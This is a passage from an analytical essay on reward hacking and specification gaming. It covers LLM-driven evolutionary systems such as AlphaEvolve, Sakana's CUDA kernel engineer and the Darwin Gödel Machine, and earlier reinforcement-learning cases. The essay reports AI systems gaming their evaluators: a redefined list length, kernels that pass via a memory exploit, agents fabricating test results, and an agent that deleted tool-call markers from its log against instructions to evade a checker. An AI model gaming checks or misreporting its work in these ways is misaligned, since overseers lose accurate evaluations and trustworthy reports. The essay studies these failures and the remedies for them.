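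This is direct evidence that reward hacking shaped a design, and the reason given is a practical one about long training runs. DeepSeek still used a learned reward in the full model's last stage of training, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated. That stage covered all kinds of requests, and a network trained on preferences supplied part of the reward. DeepSeek concedes that building a reliable reward is inherently difficult for some tasks, and many everyday requests have no answer that a rule could check.

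Replacing a reward model with a test suite removes the reward model's errors, but a language model can still exploit whatever the tests leave out, as evolved programs did. GenProg's tests involved no learned judge, yet most of the patches that passed them were wrong. The coding model that Beigi's group trained on incomplete tests also learned to exploit the loopholes in those tests.

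## When language models do the evolving

In some recent evolutionary systems, a language model writes the mutations and the surviving programs are selected by an automatic score. These systems' designers are in much the same position as Sims or the GenProg team, so earlier cases of evolved systems gaming their objectives should have been more useful to them than to anyone else working with language models.

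AlphaEvolve, the best known of these systems, works in a loop. Google DeepMind introduced it in 2025, and Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

1. The user describes the problem in ordinary language and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, the code that serves as the fitness function.
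2. The system picks some of the better-scoring programs and puts them in a prompt, along with the user's description and advice.
3. The language model writes changed versions of those programs.
4. The evaluator runs each new program within a fixed time limit and scores it.
5. The higher-scoring programs become candidates for the next prompt, and the loop returns to step 2.

Only the third step differs much from the way Sims evolved walkers. A random mutation might change the length of a limb, while a language model can rewrite a whole function and produce code that still runs. AlphaEvolve therefore needs only thousands of samples from the model, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions.

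Georgiev's group mostly evolved programs that search for a mathematical object rather than programs that write it down directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the object it found. One slow call to the language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates, any of which might exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

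### Leaky evaluators in mathematics

The group saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One cause was that some evaluators tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must be positive for every *x*, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) equals 1 at all of those points and −1 halfway between them, so it passes even though it is negative for half of all *x*.

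A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. A safer check uses the function's steepest slope, *L*. If the points are a distance *h* apart, the function can't fall more than *Lh*/2 below its value at the nearest checked point, so the evaluator can require every checked value to exceed *Lh*/2. Here that threshold is about 3.14, and the cosine fails the check.

Other set-ups relied on unreliable answers from a cheap language model, and the search exploited those too. Georgiev's group recommend careful, robust evaluators. For some results they also had a stronger safeguard, which would rule out a construction that worked only in the cases tested. When AlphaEvolve found a promising family of point sets, they asked a second AI system to prove a formula for the sets' size, and they compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases. In one instance a third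 system rewrote the proof so that a computer could check it line by line.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how users cope with such exploits. They recruited 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe, some of whom rarely write code. After a 45-minute introduction, the mathematicians could use AlphaEvolve freely on problems they chose. The study lasted three months and covered more than 2,300 experiments. The team interviewed participants after three or four weeks of use, and two researchers independently sorted the interviews and the messages from a shared discussion channel into themes.

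Reward hacking was one of the main themes. One participant said that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length." Python allows this because an object's class can define what the built-in function `len()` returns, so `len()` can return 1,000 for a list of 12 points. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but in a case like this it controls the object that the evaluator measures. A user could prevent this by copying the points into a plain array before counting them.

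To catch such problems early, the team built a critique agent, a language model that reads the experiment's set-up before the run starts. Its prompt describes patterns that had led to exploits while the team was developing AlphaEvolve. The agent uses these patterns as a checklist for a particular evaluator, whereas Krakovna compiled her list for people to read.

Bäuerle's group say that the agent was good at spotting common exploits, but new ones still often appeared during evolution. Participants learned to start with short runs, checking the results and tightening the evaluator after each, before committing to a run of several days. The paper doesn't compare exploits with and without the agent, and the group concede that they have limited evidence that their tools are effective. They all work for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, though that gives them no obvious reason to exaggerate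 how often it exploits flaws in its evaluators.

Tightening an evaluator can also leave the search with too little guidance. One participant wanted to solve a covering problem with as few hyperplanes (flat slices through a many-dimensional space) as possible. Counting only complete solutions gave no measure of progress, so the participant and the AlphaEvolve team discussed partial credit. The participant objected that in this kind of problem, 99% is very different from 100%. The team suggested a heavy penalty for anything left uncovered, which would let the search pass through incomplete solutions without settling on one. The lack of partial credit had also hampered GenProg.

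### Kernels that were too fast

On 20 February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. As *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a language model first translates an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel. An evolutionary stage then tries to make the kernel faster. The system scores kernels by running time and accepts only those whose output matches PyTorch's. Each prompt contains up to five earlier kernels that passed this check, ordered from slowest to fastest, and a request for a better one.

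Sakana ran its AI CUDA Engineer on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark and reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of them. The median speedup on those 186 was 1.52 times, and a few operations ran at least 50 times faster. Within days, outsiders had tried and failed to reproduce the speedups. Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, according to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

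Sakana's brief description fits a trick listed in *KernelBench v0.1*, by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab. The kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its "output" from memory that the program has used before. If PyTorch's correct answer is still there, the kernel passes with a very short runtime. Overwriting the memory before each test would stop this. The same list includes programs that call a library function instead of doing the computation themselves, and programs that contain a genuine kernel but never run it.

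As with Feldt's brake, a simple physical check could have exposed the problem. A chip that can read three terabytes a second needs at least a third of a millisecond to read one gigabyte from memory. If a kernel has to read that much and its measured time is shorter, it hasn't done all the required work.

In September the company published a more thorough fix. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times, leaving less than a quarter of the apparent gain. Some cheating kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster, and a single false speedup of 120 times adds about 0.6 to an average over 200 tasks.

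Many of the flaws were in the tasks themselves. Some outputs hardly changed when the inputs did, and others were much smaller than the rounding error, so a kernel could pass without computing much. KernelBench also tested each task on only one input shape. The new benchmark varies the inputs and starting values and measures running time in several ways.

The team also added three language models that check for compilation, memory and numerical errors before a kernel runs on the chip. They were right about 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, respectively, on sets of 30 kernels where guessing would score 50%. They save testing time but are too unreliable to replace the tests, and they check for mistakes more than for ways of gaming the tests.

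Sakana had published its archive of about 30,000 kernels for others to use, including as training data. A year later, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used the archive for comparison. For each of 59 problems, the researchers took the fastest supposedly correct kernel and checked whether it was gaming the test or merely calling PyTorch. If it was, they moved on to the next fastest. These checks matter because sorting a flawed archive by speed puts the fake kernels first.

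### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evolves coding agents, programs that use a language model to edit software. It starts with one simple agent, which rewrites its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps every version that can still edit code. It chooses parents from this archive, favouring high scorers with few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

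The gain on SWE-bench seems mostly genuine. The best agent evolved on it also solved 28.9% of Polyglot, a different benchmark where loopholes specific to SWE-bench would not have helped. The original agent solved 14.2% of Polyglot.

The exploit appeared in a side experiment. Agents sometimes wrote that they had run a test and gave a made-up result, when they had run nothing. To detect this, the researchers had the software insert markers into its log whenever an agent used a tool. If the model wrote those markers itself, it was imitating a tool call. An agent earned up to one point per task for avoiding such imitations, and up to one more for using tools every time it called the model.

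One agent reached the maximum average score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It removed the markers from the log, though the researchers had told it not to, and the checker could no longer detect the tool results that the model was still inventing. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting tool output that didn't come from a real call, but a ranking by score would have placed it below the agent that cheated.

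Zhang's group had already hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Ofria had the same partial success when he disguised his test. Hiding the checker couldn't protect the markers, because the agent could edit the code that contained them. A log that the agent couldn't edit would have been safer.

### Old faults and better-informed mutations

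These evaluators had faults similar to those in earlier evolution experiments. The agent that removed the markers did much the same as the evolved program that deleted GenProg's answer files. Kernels that passed because the inputs never changed shape resemble Ellefsen's networks, which did well because food and poison always alternated. Sakana's repair was to vary whatever a kernel should not depend on, which is the second step of Jakobi's 1997 method.

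Language models differ from the older searches mainly in the mutations they can make. GenProg could only delete or copy existing code, so it could have produced a list with a false length only if the program already contained something similar. A language model trained on a great deal of Python can write a class that redefines `len()`, along with other exploits that take a few lines of ordinary code but were out of reach for the older searches.

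Language models also pass on exploits in a new way. Sims's creatures inherited a trick through copied genes. In Sakana's system, a kernel that gets the fastest time by cheating appears as the last and best example in the next prompt, and the model may generalise from it.

The same knowledge can also help prevent gaming, since a model can read a description of the goal or look for flaws in an evaluator. Sims could not tell his creatures what he meant by walking. But the agent that removed the markers did so despite clear instructions, and selection acted only on its score.

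None of these projects tested whether language models game their evaluators more often than random mutation does. An experimenter could do so by giving both kinds of search the same flawed evaluator and judging the results on tasks held back from both. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses held-back tasks, much as Smith's group did for GenProg, to study thousands of runs by three leading models, but it compares language models only with one another.

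### Evolving the model itself

Evolution can also replace reinforcement learning as the method for training a language model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report that this makes reward hacking less likely. Their method makes 30 copies of a model, adds small random changes to all of each copy's billions of parameters, and scores the copies. It then updates the original parameters *θ* by

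*θ* ← *θ* + *α* · (1/*N*) · Σ *Z*ₙ*ε*ₙ

where *N* is 30, *ε*ₙ is the random change made to copy *n*, *Z*ₙ is how far that copy's reward was above or below average, and *α* sets the size of the step. The model moves towards changes that helped and away from changes that hurt.

The team compared this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers, also 30 here, and makes the better ones more likely. The task was to teach a model with 7 billion parameters to answer briefly. For an answer *y* and the shortest correct answer *s*, the reward was

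−|length(*y*) − length(*s*)|

They trained on two questions, tested on eight others and ran each setting four times. The table gives averages and standard deviations. The team must have rescaled the reward for reporting, since the formula never gives a positive number.

| Method | Drift penalty | Reward | Drift from original model | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | in some runs |
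| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | in some runs |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | none |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | none |
| Evolution, smaller changes | none | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | none |
| Evolution, larger changes | none | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | none |

In the GRPO runs that hacked the reward, the model wrote short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages exclude those runs, which may be why GRPO appears to drift least without a penalty. A small penalty prevented the hacking, and the evolved models did not hack the reward even without one.

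This difference is real, but it comes from one very small task. If evolution hacked the reward in 31% of runs, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no hacking in the eight runs shown here.

The task is also an unusually mild test, because nonsense scores no higher than a correct answer. The reward ignores correctness, so when the right answer is "No", any two characters earn full marks. The experiment therefore shows which of two equally rewarded habits each method tends to fall into. It provides little evidence about cases like Sims's, where the exploit scored higher and evolution found it readily.

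Qiu and colleagues suggest that their method resists hacking because it rewards a neighbourhood of slightly different models, and an exploit that works only with very precise parameters will fail in most of them. The calculation for Jakobi's randomised simulators applies here, with the noise in the model instead of the simulator. By the same reasoning, the method offers no protection against an exploit that survives small changes. For example, a toppling tower still topples if it is a little taller or thinner. To support a general claim that the method resists hacking, the team would need several tasks in which a robust exploit scores higher than the intended behaviour.

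### What these projects cited

The table covers what each project cites when it discusses gamed scores, rather than everything in its reference list.

| Project | Score | Exploit | Fix | Cited on gamed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, Georgiev and colleagues | the user's evaluator | conditions checked only at some points | stricter evaluators, proofs for some results | nothing |
| AlphaEvolve, Bäuerle and colleagues | the user's evaluator | a list with a false length | critique agent, short trial runs | nothing |
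| Sakana's kernels, Lange and colleagues | running time, if the output is correct | memory exploit, weak tasks | varied inputs, better timing | a review by METR, an AI safety evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | signs of invented tool use | removed the markers | hidden checker, only partly effective | Skalse's definition, Goodhart's law |
| Evolution strategies, Qiu and colleagues | length of the answer | meaningless symbols (GRPO only) | averaging over altered models | three papers on language models, including Gao's |

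Bäuerle's group write that reward hacking is common in evolutionary systems, but give no source. They cite the safety researchers' 2017 grid environments only as an example of work on value alignment.

Three of the projects draw explicitly on evolutionary research. Sakana's first report and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use Stanley and Lehman's idea of keeping earlier solutions as stepping stones to new ones. Qiu's group base their explanation of why evolution resists hacking on a 2018 paper by Lehman, Clune, Stanley and one other author. But when they discuss systems gaming their objectives, all three draw on safety research or work on language models.

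The authors must have known about the older cases. Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, also helped write the 2018 anecdote collection. The paper cites a 2020 article on safety that he wrote with Lehman and Adrien Ecoffet, but not the collection. Two of Qiu's co-authors, Hodjat and Miikkulainen, contributed the stories about the multiplexer and the tic-tac-toe player.

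## Whether the failure would have been recognised without either record

Researchers would very probably still have noticed that optimised systems exploit the way they are scored, even if Krakovna had never compiled her list and Lehman's group had never collected the evolutionary anecdotes. Several researchers noticed it apparently without drawing on either record.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

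*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a reinforcement learner that had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) described the balancing task for a Danish magazine. In that task, the learner received the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars, and how fast each was changing. At each moment it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average it fell about 500 times before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

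Randløv saw a great practical advantage in the trainer not needing to know the right action, only which states are good and which to avoid. That was enough for balancing, because it is easy to define when a bicycle has fallen. A distant goal is harder to learn, because a beginner rarely reaches it by accident and so gets nothing to learn from. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore borrowed shaping from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for each step towards a trick.

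The researchers rewarded progress but did not penalise retreat, which led to the circling described earlier. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function." The circles had a radius of 20 to 50 metres, so the "tiny circles" in Armstrong's list were up to 100 metres across.

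The soccer robot that vibrated against the ball is a less certain case of independent discovery. David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. Retellings usually put it beside the bicycle as a case from reinforcement learning. But *Evolving Team Darwin United* describes how Andre and Teller used genetic programming, a form of evolutionary computation, to produce their team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. They gave it a complex fitness function that rewarded good play even when nobody scored. Russell heard about the vibrating player privately, so it may have come from some other project, but this team is the obvious candidate. If it did come from this team, one of the best-known cases credited to reinforcement learning is part of the evolutionary record.

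### Why one loop pays and another doesn't

Klassen's slides include a small problem that shows what went wrong with the bicycle. Four points, A to D, lie in a row, and the goal is just beyond D. Each step between neighbouring points earns a reward of -1, and the step from D to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards D.

If the designer subtracts nothing extra for going back, a trip from A to B and back to A scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the learner can repeat it forever. The potential-based version assigns the points values of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. It adds the change in value to the reward, so a step backwards loses an extra 3.

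| Behaviour, starting at A | No bonus | One-sided bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| To the goal, with one step back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| 200 trips from A to B and back, never reaching the goal | −400 | 200 | −400 |

With the one-sided bonus, dithering scores higher than going straight to the goal, and never arriving scores higher than both. The potential-based bonus adds the same 9 points to every route to the goal and nothing to any loop, so the three behaviours rank as they would without a bonus.

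The sizes of the bonus and the step penalty matter too. A one-sided bonus of 1.5 would have been harmless here, because each round trip would have lost half a point. A designer who tried that first might conclude that one-sided bonuses are safe, and then see one exploited on a task with no step penalty.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. Let *γ* be the discount factor, a number of at most 1 by which each later step's reward counts for less. The bonus for moving from state *s* to *s*′ should be

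*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ is any function of the state. Over *T* steps, weighting the bonus at step *t* by *γ*ᵗ, the total comes to

*γ*ᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀)

because each state in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If Φ is zero wherever an attempt can end, every completed attempt from the same start gets the same total, −Φ(*s*₀), so the bonus can't change which policy is best. Ng's group also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, a bonus of any other form may make a worse policy look optimal.

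The abstract of "Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" (1999) traces "some well-known 'bugs'" in reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. Reinforcement-learning researchers were therefore already familiar with this kind of failure long before either collection appeared.

The theorem concerns the best policy, and a learner may still fail to find it. In one of the more careful tests, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that saw only nearby squares to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a gap in a line of wall or lava. They ran each condition ten times on each of the two tasks. With no bonus, 19 of 20 runs learned the task. With a one-sided bonus for getting closer to the goal, none did, and nearly every test attempt ended in a loop. Moving back and forth between two squares forever earned about 2 in discounted bonuses, whereas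 reaching the goal earned at most 1. With a potential-based bonus using the same distances, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

But that form also rewarded stepping into lava. The theorem requires Φ to be zero wherever an attempt ends, including in the lava. With values that rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, a step into lava halfway across earned a bonus of 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Bonuses along the rest of the route offset this difference, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. With the straight-line measure of distance, 53% of early attempts on the lava task ended in death, compared with 23% without a bonus.

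Khabibullaev and Dandekar narrowed the agents' view and based the bonus on distance along the shortest open path. On the wall task, 3 of 10 runs then looped and never learned, although all 10 had learned without a bonus. The researchers suspected a small reward that discounting leaves in the bonus at every step, even when the agent stands still. They reversed its sign, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause is unknown.

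### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher encountered the failure in 2017 while training a network to summarise news articles. They trained one version in the usual way, to predict the next word of summaries written by people, and a second by reinforcement learning to maximise ROUGE, which measures overlap with a human summary. They trained a third on a mixture of the two. Then they asked people to give summaries of 100 articles a score out of ten.

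| Trained on | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE alone | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The highest-scoring version was by far the least readable, and its summaries often trailed off into fragments. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, so a broken sentence loses few points if it contains the right ones. The mixed version was also trained on next-word prediction, which favoured complete sentences. This remedy resembles the seismic team's use of two scores, and the work required no knowledge of evolved creatures or AI safety.

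Social scientists had described the same problem in organisations decades earlier. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr wrote about the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but reward research. The following year Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted and to distort what it is supposed to monitor.

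### Could researchers have done without the safety catalogues?

Practitioners could arguably have recognised the failure without either record, because people kept finding it independently, it is visible during training, and engineers fix what they see. If so, a list of examples would have told practitioners only what they already knew or would soon find out.

The evidence of independent discovery is good, though less extensive than it looks. The soccer robot was probably an evolved player. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the 1999 theorem as a response to the bicycle, so the two count as one discovery. Russell later became a prominent AI safety researcher, so the theorem is part of that field's own background. The bicycle is still a strong case, because Randløv's magazine article cites only work on reinforcement learning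 and AI in general, and the idea of shaping came from psychology. Given the summaries and the social scientists as well, it is hard to believe that recognising the problem depended on either collection.

Whether the failure can be seen depends on what the system produces. Randløv's article draws the bicycle's route from above for every attempt, and circles are easy to see on such a map. In *Problem and Setup*, a hobbyist's log, a small camera-guided robot first learned to drive in tight circles. Its builder was not surprised, given the stated reward, and added a penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight.

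The summaries were different, because the ROUGE score looked excellent and the problem appeared only when people read the output. Reading a sample of the output can still miss a rarer fault. If an exploit spoils one summary in a hundred, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and if the sample does contain one, a reader still has to recognise it.

A comment under *Examples of AI's behaving badly* describes two errors in school timetabling software. In the first, a program that was supposed to minimise students' trips between two buildings a kilometre apart produced a timetable with no trips at all. Someone had forgotten to enter the distances to a cafeteria, so the program treated them as zero and routed everyone through it. The users soon noticed. In the second, someone had wrongly assigned a music room to one teacher, and the program left the room empty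 whenever he was teaching at another school. This was much harder to notice because an empty room looks normal.

Engineers fix the exploits they notice. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) describes a reward for kicking the ball fast towards the goal. The designers capped the reward at 6.0 so that the robot couldn't exploit it by kicking too fast. Marklund's group warn about catastrophe but agree that designers can usually fix the cases published so far.

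But a patch often removes only the behaviour that prompted it, even where a general repair exists. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) has language models write the reward functions, and notes that these need not be potential-based and so carry no guarantee. It also warns that bonuses given at every step can favour prolonging a task. The researchers knew the theorem and had reasons to work without it, since some useful penalties, such as one for making no progress, are not potential-based.

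A serious objection to the claim that engineers would have managed by themselves is that visible failures get patched while subtle ones survive. GenProg's patches had passed as repairs until auditors read them, and human judges rewarded copied summaries. But this only partly supports the catalogues, because most of their entries are visible failures. Exposing a subtle exploit takes a second measurement, such as held-back tests or human readers, and Paulus's team used one without any prompting from AI safety.

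A defender of the catalogues could answer that people take a second measurement only if they suspect the first, and that fifty examples are a good reason for suspicion. This is plausible, and close to Krakovna's own argument for the list, but there is little evidence for it. A user of the list reported that it supplied real examples for talks about AI risk, which shows that it helped people explain the problem, but not that anyone training a model checked the results more carefully. One could test this by giving several teams the same flawed reward, showing the list to half of them, and counting how many in each half notice the flaw.

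### What a shared name changed

Another objection is that, without a shared name for the failure, people were surprised each time they discovered it. The bicycle circled in 1998, as did the boat in OpenAI's 2016 report and the hobbyist's robot. When a reader of Armstrong's 2015 list asked whether this failure had a catchy name, others suggested perverse incentives, the cobra effect, the law of unintended consequences, Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and, mistakenly, a Red Queen race.

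Having a name for the failure doesn't stop people from being surprised by it, however. Amodei had co-written the 2016 safety paper, which discussed reward hacking at length, six months before he and Clark published the boat race example. The team had still assumed that the game's score would reflect a well-run race, although they may have made that assumption before the paper came out. The existing reinforcement-learning idea of a "shaping bug" would not have helped them either, since they had added no shaping reward.

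The name more plausibly affected what researchers did after the surprise. Amodei and Clark published the boat's behaviour as a finding in its own right, whereas Cheney's team had fixed their vibrating robots and left them out of the paper, as evolutionary researchers usually did. A failure seems more worth reporting when it looks like part of a general problem rather than just a mistake in the set-up.

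Early naming may also have sped up measurement, though the evidence is mixed. The auditors of program repair counted bad patches in 2015, before the safety paper appeared. Paulus's team measured the gap between ROUGE and readability without using the safety vocabulary, and Stiennon's group built on that work. Researchers would probably have made these measurements without the early naming.

The experiments by Pan's group are the best evidence that the failure would have been recognised without either record. They tested a prediction from the 2016 paper, that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more, and Jacob Steinhardt was an author of both papers. That prediction deserves more credit for the experiments than any list of examples, because Krakovna's list came two years after the prediction and contained no measurements.

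### The same test for the evolutionary record

The evolutionary record was no more necessary for recognising the problem. Reinforcement-learning researchers discovered circling without it, and evolutionary researchers often learned of the problem from experience rather than from one another. Lehman writes that nearly all of them had seen an intuitive fitness function produce undesirable behaviour. Krčah's standing towers, for example, appeared long after Sims had published a jumping score that would have prevented them. Since people within the field were still rediscovering the problem, outsiders could hardly have learned of it from the field's record.

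Without the evolutionary cases, Krakovna's list would still have more than half its entries, enough to support the general claim that systems game their objectives. The greater loss would be knowledge of how to fix the problem. Jakobi had worked out in 1997 which parts of a simulator to randomise and why. Sakana's engineers arrived at a similar remedy in 2025 only after outsiders had failed to reproduce their speedups, though it took them only about seven months.

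Writing for his fellow evolutionary researchers in 2019, Lehman took his framework from Amodei's group and proposed importing tools from AI safety. This suggests that they lacked a framework and tools of their own for studying the failure. They already recognised it, but had little reason to study it systematically while a failed simulation did them so little harm.

By contrast, later researchers did pick up the bicycle example. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite it through Ng's paper 27 years later, and they included the one-sided bonus as a control. Their references include neither Krakovna's list nor the evolutionary anecdotes. The most likely reason is that the bicycle came with a theorem. Anyone who designs a shaping reward has to decide whether to use the potential-based form, and the paper that explains that form also explains the circling. Sims's falling towers came with a good fix for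 one experiment, which a researcher working on aircraft brakes or seismic maps had no reason to look up.

Researchers wasted effort by not learning from earlier cases, but this also makes the separate cases better evidence. If Randløv and Alstrøm had read Sims and gone looking for a learner that gamed its reward, their bicycle experiment would be weaker evidence of how easily the failure arises when nobody is looking for it.
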